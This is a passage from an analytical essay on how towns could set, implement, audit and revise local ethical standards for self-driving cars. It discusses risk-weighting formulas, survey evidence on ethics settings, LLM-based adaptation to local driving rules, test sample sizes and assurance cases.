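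They list the terms that still need specification and use these figures only as illustrations:

| Term | Illustrative figure | What a locality would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of safety | No risk above 0.2 to anyone | When comfort and progress stop counting |
| Limits on probability and harm | If the chance of a collision exceeds 0.8, harm of at most 0.7; if harm exceeds 0.8, a chance of at most 0.6 | Which dangers are unacceptable |
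| Types of road user and their weights | Pedestrian 1.0, cyclist 0.8, motor vehicle 0.5 | How much extra protection vulnerable people get |
| Principles for distributing risk and their weights | Inequality 0.5, total risk 0.5 | How much total safety to give up for equality |

Real figures would have to be far smaller. One example, from EU legislation, is one death in 10 million hours of driving. The paper suggests asking the public and taking ideas from other fields, such as limits on individual radiation doses. In one earlier study, researchers asked people how likely a collision with a pedestrian would have to be before a car could leave its lane.

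Even limits that look reasonable can prohibit one path while allowing a riskier one. Under the figures in the table, a path with a 60% chance of causing the greatest possible harm is allowed, with a risk of 0.60. A path with a 61% chance of causing a harm of 0.81 is prohibited, although its risk is only 0.49.

In the worked example, the car has to hit an oncoming vehicle, a vehicle ahead, a pedestrian on the pavement or a wall. The limits rule out hitting the pedestrian. Of the other options, hitting the oncoming vehicle scores lowest at 0.38, compared with 0.49 for the vehicle ahead and 0.58 for the wall, so the car swerves into the oncoming vehicle.

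D'Amato and colleagues would have the car brake in its lane instead of involving the oncoming driver. A town that agreed with them couldn't get this result by changing the weights, because hitting the oncoming vehicle has both the lowest total risk and the least inequality of the three remaining paths. Changing the weights for pedestrians and motor vehicles wouldn't help either. The town would need an extra rule against endangering people who weren't involved. Letting a locality set every number is therefore not enough if the formula leaves out something its residents care about.

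### Errors the standard cannot correct

Geisslinger and colleagues account for uncertainty about where people will go but not for errors in detecting and locating them. Poszler and colleagues warn that cameras may be worse at recognising people with darker skin, and that laser sensors detect lorries more easily than pedestrians. If a car travelling at 50 km/h recognises one pedestrian 0.3 seconds later than another, it travels about 4 metres further before it can respond. A town can't compensate by giving pedestrians a higher weight, because the weight has no effect on someone the car hasn't detected.

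The harm model is crude as well. It treats harm as the probability of a serious injury, because Geisslinger and his co-authors chose not to decide whether death is worse than lifelong disability. A town that had decided this couldn't include its answer in the model. The American crash records they used may also be a poor guide to a city where many people ride mopeds.

Sensors can't detect other relevant facts, such as a person's motives. A pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing an attacker, and the discount for responsibility should differ between the two cases. Laws or ethics codes may also forbid the car to use age. A workable standard would rely on what the car can observe, such as walking speed or the presence of a school.

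Computing time limits how detailed the standard can be. Poszler and her co-authors give 2 milliseconds per path as an example of how long ethical calculations might take. A planner that checks paths one after another and replans every 0.1 seconds could then compare only 50 paths each time. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) tests planning at that interval, looking 4 seconds ahead, but with five ranked rules instead of 200. According to Wongpiromsarn, existing methods for planning with rulebooks can handle risk-aware rulebooks directly only if each rule uses average risk and its score adds up along the path. A cautious town that judged paths by their worst outcomes would need a harder calculation.

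### Crossing from one standard to another

Switching standards at a town boundary is difficult because the car plans its path in advance. At 50 km/h, a 4-second plan covers about 56 metres, so part of it may lie in the next town. Suppose the town the car is leaving ranks lane keeping above clearance, the next town ranks clearance above lane keeping, and a van is parked 10 metres past the boundary. To give the van enough room, the car has to cross the lane line while it is still in the first town, whose standard requires it to stay in its lane.

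The planner needs one ranking to compare whole paths, so scoring each part of a path under the rules of the town it lies in doesn't solve this. The towns could agree that the standard at the obstacle applies to the entire manoeuvre, but the car would then cross the line early, which drivers in the first town might not expect. If there is room, the car could instead slow down and begin the manoeuvre only after the boundary.

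If both towns have only refined a shared base rulebook, any path strictly worse under the base is worse in both towns, so the car has to reconsider only the priorities that differ. The towns can also put the boundary where drivers rarely face choices that depend on those priorities, and mark it with a sign so that people know which standard applies. A boundary down the middle of a street would be a bad choice, because a positioning error of a few metres could make a car switch back and forth between standards.

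### When the planner has learned to drive

All these methods assume that engineers can find the rule or weight they want to change. An end-to-end system uses a trained neural network to turn sensor data into a path, and it may have no parameter that sets how much room to give a cyclist. Retraining it on local driving could teach it to leave as much room as local drivers do, but could also teach it to speed as they do.

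One option is to build the standard into the planner's training. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* describes a planner that learns by trial and error, with risk to others included in the formula that scores its manoeuvres. In a scenario based on real traffic, on a two-way road with a queue in the opposite lane, it stayed well behind a cyclist, while a comparison planner without ethical constraints tried to overtake and came uncomfortably close. This one chosen scenario shows that such training can work, but not how reliably. A town that wanted to weight the risks differently would normally need a newly trained planner, unless the designers had made the weights an input.

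Language models can adapt a car's driving to local rules without retraining. In *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a planned manoeuvre, a description of the scene and the local driver's handbook. GPT-4 chose keywords to search the handbook, then used the paragraphs containing them to revise the plan. When a car planned to turn right at a red light in New York City, GPT-4 changed the plan because the city forbids such turns unless a sign permits them.

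To test the method on driving data, the researchers trained a separate language-model planner on recordings from Singapore, where people drive on the left, and ran it on recordings from Boston, where they drive on the right. With instructions based on the handbook, the planner's average distance from the human driver's path fell very slightly, from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, as did its collision rate, from 0.58% to 0.56%. Neither measure shows whether the car obeyed Boston's rules, and the other road users in the recordings couldn't react to it.

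Li and colleagues also asked 24 people to judge the instructions for eight situations. In about 70% of their answers, people judged that the instructions strictly followed the local law, and in 83% they rated the instructions very or extremely useful. The researchers separately checked 50 examples for each of four basic situations, such as a red light, and found no dangerous instructions. With only 50 examples per situation, though, the true rate of dangerous instructions in any one of them could still be as high as about 6%.

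One of their own examples shows why such checks need local knowledge. The model's instruction was to move right when an emergency vehicle approached from behind on a German motorway. In slow or stationary traffic, German drivers have to form a corridor, with cars in the left lane moving left and all others moving right, so the instruction would be wrong for a car in the left lane. A handbook also omits unwritten customs such as crossing the painted island in Bucharest.

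The researchers considered the method too slow to control a moving car and found that it depended heavily on accurate descriptions of the scene. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so newer models may be faster and less dependent on those descriptions. But a faster model would still need a test that measures compliance with local rules.

Engineers could also keep the local standard outside the learned system. Wongpiromsarn's rulebook can compare paths from any source, including a neural network, so engineers could have the network generate several paths and use the rulebook to select one. The town's priorities would then be explicit, and engineers could change them without retraining the network. But a network trained where nobody crosses the line to pass a cyclist may never generate a wide pass, so that option wouldn't be among the paths the rulebook compares.

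## Checking the vehicle against the contract and revising it

People may refuse to buy or ride in a car that follows the local standard, because a car that divides risk fairly will sometimes put its passengers in more danger than a car designed to protect them first.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of American residents. In one, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

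People approved of cars that minimise deaths more than they wanted to buy them. When participants imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying such a car was 19 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In a different survey, participants divided 100 points between several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves.

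A law requiring such cars was unpopular too. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 if the government did not regulate its algorithm and 21 if it did. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that, by delaying a safer technology, regulation might cause more deaths than it prevented, though they cautioned that opinion on such a new issue could change.

Later studies found a smaller gap. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan. In the UK, 55% thought all cars should save the most lives and 46% would choose that setting for themselves. In Japan, 55% thought all cars should save pedestrians and 57% would choose that setting for themselves. But when participants imagined a young relative who often rode in the car, the share choosing to protect the occupants rose from 23% to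 57% in the UK and from 16% to 40% in Japan.

Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, measure the effect of seeing a crash from both sides. Three hundred participants divided £50,000 between a car that would swerve to save ten pedestrians and one that would stay on course to save its passenger. Among participants whose scenario was about themselves, those who imagined being only the passenger gave the swerving car about £20,000, while those told they could be either the passenger or a pedestrian gave it about £40,000. A second experiment with 300 people had almost the same result.

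The researchers intended an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian, but the description did not state the odds. Someone who assumed an equal chance of being any of the 11 people would expect a 10 in 11 chance of surviving if the car swerved, so self-interest may explain part of the result.

A bigger problem for compliance is that a buyer's own car affects her mainly while she is riding in it, while her safety on foot depends on other people's cars. Thinking as both passenger and pedestrian gives her a reason to vote for a rule that binds every car, but much less reason to buy an impartial car on her own.

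### Mandatory or personal settings

Suppose owners can choose between an impartial setting and one that favours them. This table shows the risk to one owner, in invented units:

| | All other cars are impartial | All other cars favour their owners |
|---|---|---|
| Her car is impartial | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Her car favours her | 0.8 | 1.5 |

An owner is safer in a car that favours her, whatever other owners do. But if all owners reason this way, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which each has a risk of 1.5 instead of the 1.0 they would have if all cars were impartial. If the risks rise steadily as more owners switch to selfish cars, those who switch are better off than under universal impartiality only until about 29% of cars are selfish. Owners who keep impartial cars are worse off from the first switch.

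Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller used this structure in 2017 to defend a mandatory ethics setting. They argued that it is in people's own interest to accept a car that might sacrifice them, because leaving the choice to individuals would probably lead to the dilemma. Lin had also opposed adjustable settings in *Here's a Terrible Idea* (2014).

Takaguchi and colleagues favour personal settings because they expect more people to buy cars that offer them. In the UK, 74% of participants said they were likely to buy a driverless car, but that fell to 47% if every car had to protect its occupants. In Japan, the share fell from 82% to 60% if every car had to protect pedestrians. About 77% in the UK and 79% in Japan would probably buy a car with at least one of the three settings.

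Letting buyers choose the setting is therefore safer only if it increases sales enough to offset the added risk from selfish settings. Suppose a human-driven car contributes 10 units of risk, an impartial self-driving car 1.0 and a selfish one 1.5. If half of all drivers would buy an impartial car and three-quarters would buy one with a setting they could choose, the average risk is 5.5 under the mandate and about 3.6 under free choice, even if every buyer chooses the selfish setting. With these figures, free choice is safer if it raises sales by more than about 6%. Once self-driving cars have replaced all the others, the mandate is safer, so Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with personal settings and require a single one later.

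The evidence for the increase in sales is weak, however. Participants gave the higher figures of 74% and 82% before reading anything about how cars would choose whom to save, so the later drop may partly reflect the unpleasant subject rather than the loss of choice. Owners who had paid for a selfish setting would also resist giving it up.

Sales are also much less of a worry for ordinary driving, since Krügel and Uhl's participants accepted slightly more risk to themselves to protect a larger group. A mandatory passing distance would probably put off few buyers.

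*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics setting, whether mandatory or personal. That could mean leaving out any program for choosing victims in a crash, but it can't apply to overtaking, because any distance the car leaves divides risk among road users in some way.

Owners would still be tempted to cheat under a mandate. In the table, an owner who secretly altered her car's software would lower her own risk from 1.0 to 0.8, so someone would have to check cars on the road as well as the version the manufacturer submitted for approval.

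### Taking advantage of a known rule

People outside the car can undermine the contract too. In 2018, the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball analysed crossings as a game between pedestrians and cautious self-driving cars. Pedestrians normally wait partly because a human driver might not stop. If they know a self-driving car will stop, they can step out with little fear.

Suppose stepping out in front of a human driver carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious injury, and stepping out in front of a self-driving car carries a 1 in 10 million chance. A pedestrian who would accept a 1 in a million chance to save 20 seconds waits for the human driver to pass but walks in front of the self-driving car. If five people a minute do this on a busy street and each delays the car by 8 seconds, the car stands still for 40 seconds of every minute.

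The town could respond by adding signals, putting up barriers, fining pedestrians who step out, or accepting the delay. It can't solve this by making the car a little more willing to hit people. Pedestrians wait today partly because they fear being hit, and a contractualist might welcome the end of an arrangement based on that fear. Millard-Ball thought that self-driving cars might encourage neighbourhoods designed for walking, although the delays could also discourage people from using the cars.

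A rule that protects the most vulnerable person can also put people at greater risk for taking precautions. Under maximin, a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists hits the one wearing a helmet, though such crashes are probably too rare to discourage people from wearing helmets.

Overtaking is different because it happens every day. Suppose a town caps the risk to a cyclist, and a car can meet the cap by leaving 1.5 metres for a cyclist without a helmet or 1.1 metres for one with a helmet. Both cyclists then face the same risk, so the helmet saves the car's passengers time but doesn't make its wearer any safer during the pass. A town can avoid this by having cars calculate the distance as if nobody wore a helmet, though passengers would then wait slightly longer to overtake.

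### Brake hard and never swerve

Swerving creates a more dangerous opportunity for abuse. Héder, a researcher at the Hungarian institute SZTAKI, points out that if cars are known to swerve to save a group, someone could jump in front of one to make it kill its passengers. An attacker who could fool the car's object detection might not need to jump. A pedestrian might also leap out of the way and into the car's new path. Héder says that people often change their minds about sacrificing one person to save many when they hear of such cases, but he gives no figures.

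He proposes instead that the car brake hard in these emergencies and never swerve. He presents this as a contractarian proposal, in which industry would offer a simple rule and ask all road users to accept it as a compromise, without claiming to have found the moral truth. He thinks agreement is easier here than on many social questions because the same person may walk in the morning, cycle during the day and take an automated cab in the evening.

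The rule is easy to understand and test, and it prevents people from making the car harm its passengers. People could still make the car stop by stepping in front of it, but delay is a much smaller harm than death. Like D'Amato and colleagues' rules, the rule needs no survival estimates.

The rule is too strict as it stands, though. If a pedestrian steps out and the opposite lane is empty, the car brakes and may hit her even though it could have steered around her safely. D'Amato and colleagues would let the car cross the line then. Héder accepts that his rule would cause some deaths that a human driver might have prevented, but he expects people to adapt to predictable cars, making such emergencies rarer.

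Whether pedestrians have reason to accept the rule depends on the car's speed, which the proposal doesn't specify. Suppose someone steps out 15 metres ahead of a car that needs half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². The car stops just in time if it was travelling at 43 km/h, but at 50 km/h it hits her at about 29 km/h. A rule that the car never swerves is much easier to accept if the car must also drive slowly enough to stop in time wherever people are likely to step out.

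Héder compares his proposal to the early days of the motor car, when pedestrians gave up parts of the street they had been using and received traffic lights in return. Such a compromise can be uneven. Pedestrians lost space, and young children still can't reliably follow the rules they are expected to keep. A contractualist would ask why the people with the least protection should have to adapt the most.

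### How many crossings are enough

To check a car, auditors need a definition of failure that they can observe. At a crossing, a car might fail if it drives on when a pedestrian is waiting and it has room to stop gently.

Auditors can begin with scenario tests on a track or in a simulation, changing the car's speed, the light and the pedestrian's clothing or walking pace. These tests can include situations too rare or dangerous to wait for on the road. But they cover only the situations somebody thought of, and Rahwan warned that software may behave differently in a simulation, so auditors also need road data.

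The car's own records aren't enough, because a pedestrian it never detected won't appear in them as a failure. Roadside cameras or human observers would catch some of these cases. They could also show whether the car fails more often with some groups of people. If the true failure rate were 1% for one group and 2% for another, auditors would need about 2,300 crossings by each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

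Suppose the town requires a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent crossings is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *p* = 0.001, this chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 crossings. If a car completes that many without a failure, the auditors can be 95% confident that it meets the requirement. If it fails once, they would need about 4,700 crossings for the same confidence.

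Local standards increase the number of crossings needed. If 20 districts each need their own proof, the car has to complete 60,000 crossings. Testing only 3,000 in total would leave 150 per district. In a district where the car fails on average once in every 100 crossings, ten times the limit, it would still have a 22% chance of completing all 150 without a failure.

Even 60,000 crossings may be too few. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 everywhere, each district would have a 5% chance of passing by luck, and there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. To be 95% confident about all 20 at once, auditors would need about 6,000 crossings in each, or 120,000 in total. They could reduce this by pooling districts with the same rules and similar streets, but they would have to justify assuming that the car behaves the same way in all of them.

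These numbers are manageable, since 50 cars that each meet 40 waiting pedestrians a day produce 60,000 observations in a month. Collecting them is far easier than driving the distance that Goodall calculates is needed to show that a car causes fewer deaths than a human driver. A town can therefore find out fairly soon whether cars follow its rule about crossings, although it will take much longer to learn whether the rule prevents deaths.

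The calculation assumes that crossings are independent, so a thousand crossings at one junction on sunny afternoons provide much less evidence than a thousand spread across different streets and weather conditions. A software update may change how the car behaves, so auditors would have to repeat at least some of the tests.

### Making the case to a regulator

Test results show whether a car follows a rule, but not whether the town agreed to that rule. An assurance case links the test results to what the town agreed. Like the safety case that the new UN regulation requires, it divides a broad claim into narrower ones and supports each with evidence.

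Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, extend the method to ethics. The main claim is that the car behaves, and continues to behave, in a way that is ethically appropriate for its environment. For a town that wants cars to leave cyclists 1.5 metres, the supporting claims might look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The developers followed professional standards | Audits and development records |
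| The ethical requirements are clear and fit local law and norms | Traffic law, surveys and a public consultation |
| The design preserves their intent | A record of how 1.5 metres became a limit in the planner |
| The car meets the requirements | Scenario tests and measured passes |
| The developers find and correct conflicts that emerge later | Monitoring of software updates, road changes and learned behaviour |

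The method also makes developers state how they have distributed risk. UK law requires them to make a system's overall risk as low as reasonably practicable, but several designs may meet this requirement while protecting different people. Suppose human drivers impose 10 units of risk on cyclists and 4 on car occupants, and two designs each reduce the total from 14 to 8. One lowers both risks by 3, leaving cyclists with 7 and occupants with 1. The other leaves each group with 4. Menon and Alexander call the aims behind these designs "fairness in improvement" and "fairness in outcome", and want the public to know which aim a developer has chosen. Without this, people can't give informed consent to the risks they bear.

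An assurance case can be honest without being fair, because Menon and Alexander's template doesn't exclude selfish motives such as protecting a company's reputation. The developer has to argue that the car's ethics fit local norms, but Menon and Alexander take this to mean that the car behaves as the public would reasonably expect. People can object to behaviour they expect, as passengers in Kampala do when motorcycle taxis speed. An assurance case for a social contract would therefore need evidence of what people accept, including those most at risk. Menon and Alexander also leave applying the template to a working case study for future work.

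*Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 39003, is less demanding. It lists ethical matters for designers to consider, including unavoidable collisions, yielding to emergency vehicles and protecting other road users. It recommends universal values such as human dignity while allowing for local differences. It also covers checks after implementation and re-evaluation after updates to the control system.

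But the standard doesn't require any particular outcome or provide a method for reaching one. Manufacturers can certify for themselves that they have addressed the listed matters, so a town could not learn from a certificate how much room a car leaves cyclists. The guidance also applies only to cars that can drive themselves everywhere, so it excludes robotaxis confined to an approved area.

### Who may reopen the contract

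Surveys, streets and software all change, so a standard that passes every test today may not suit the town in five years. Gros and colleagues propose to keep their ethical goal function up to date through a socio-technological feedback loop, which consists of four connected loops:

- **Governance:** regulators keep the rules within legal and moral limits and adapt them to changing expectations.
- **Design:** engineers turn public preferences, such as the weights from a choice experiment, into rules for the car.
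- **Development:** engineers build the system and verify that it meets the design.
- **Operation:** people configure the car for a particular setting, observe it in use and report back to the other loops.

Next, the researchers plan to show people simulated decisions by the car, along with the reasons for them. If participants consistently object to decisions involving legality, for example, the researchers might change how the formula treats legality or add a feature they had missed.

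Showing people the reasons improves on asking only about outcomes, because they may accept a decision but reject the principle behind it. But Gros and colleagues don't specify who may start a revision or how often revisions should happen. Manufacturers shouldn't have sole control, because they gain from loosening any rule that slows their cars. A council that hears mostly from motorists has a similar bias.

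A town could make it easier to tighten a rule than to loosen it. If measured failures exceeded the agreed limit, a review would start automatically. A fairly small number of people who bear the risk, such as wheelchair users at a crossing, could also demand one. Any change that increased someone's risk would need a full consultation. But standards would tend to become more cautious over time, so the town would also need regular reviews at which it could relax a rule that had proved unnecessary.

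Annual reviews would probably be too frequent. With 1,000 respondents in each survey, a change in opinion has to exceed about 4.4 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If support for a wider passing distance fell from 52% to 48%, it would no longer have a majority, but the change could easily be due to chance. A town that revised its rule every time this happened would confuse cyclists and drivers and force auditors to start testing again. It could instead review the standard perhaps every three years and require a clear majority for any change, while correcting serious dangers immediately.

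### Changes the vehicles caused

Self-driving cars may change the evidence a town uses to revise its standard. Suppose 40% of human drivers yield at a crossing, and self-driving cars, which make up 30% of traffic, always yield. Observers would record a yielding rate of 58%. Yielding would appear to be the custom among most drivers, even though no human driver had changed their behaviour. Researchers should therefore count human drivers separately, though some of them may still be copying the self-driving cars.

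Surveys can mislead in a similar way. Suppose 30 out of 100 cyclists think cars pass too close, and 20 of those 30 give up cycling. A new survey of the remaining 80 would find only 10 objectors, or 12.5%. Dissatisfaction would seem to have fallen by more than half, even though nobody had changed their mind. To avoid this, researchers should survey the same people each time, including those who have stopped cycling.

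If a town introduces self-driving cars in some districts before others, it can estimate how much of a real change in opinion the cars caused. Suppose half the residents in every district initially accept passes at 1.2 metres. Two years later, the share is 65% in districts with the cars and 58% in districts without them. If opinion would otherwise have moved in the same way in both, the cars account for 7 of the 15 points gained in the districts that had them. The comparison works best if the town chooses the early districts at random, because a company would probably start where people already liked its cars. The town has to plan the comparison before the cars arrive, because it becomes impossible once they are everywhere.

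A change in opinion that the vehicles caused may still be a good reason to revise the standard, unless people have only become resigned to how the cars drive. After hundreds of safe passes at 1.2 metres, one person may say in a survey that the distance is acceptable because she has learned that the passes are less dangerous than she thought. Another may give the same answer because he no longer expects anything better, though he finds the passes as frightening as ever. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking how dangerous they think the passes are and what distance they would choose if the town were deciding for the first time.
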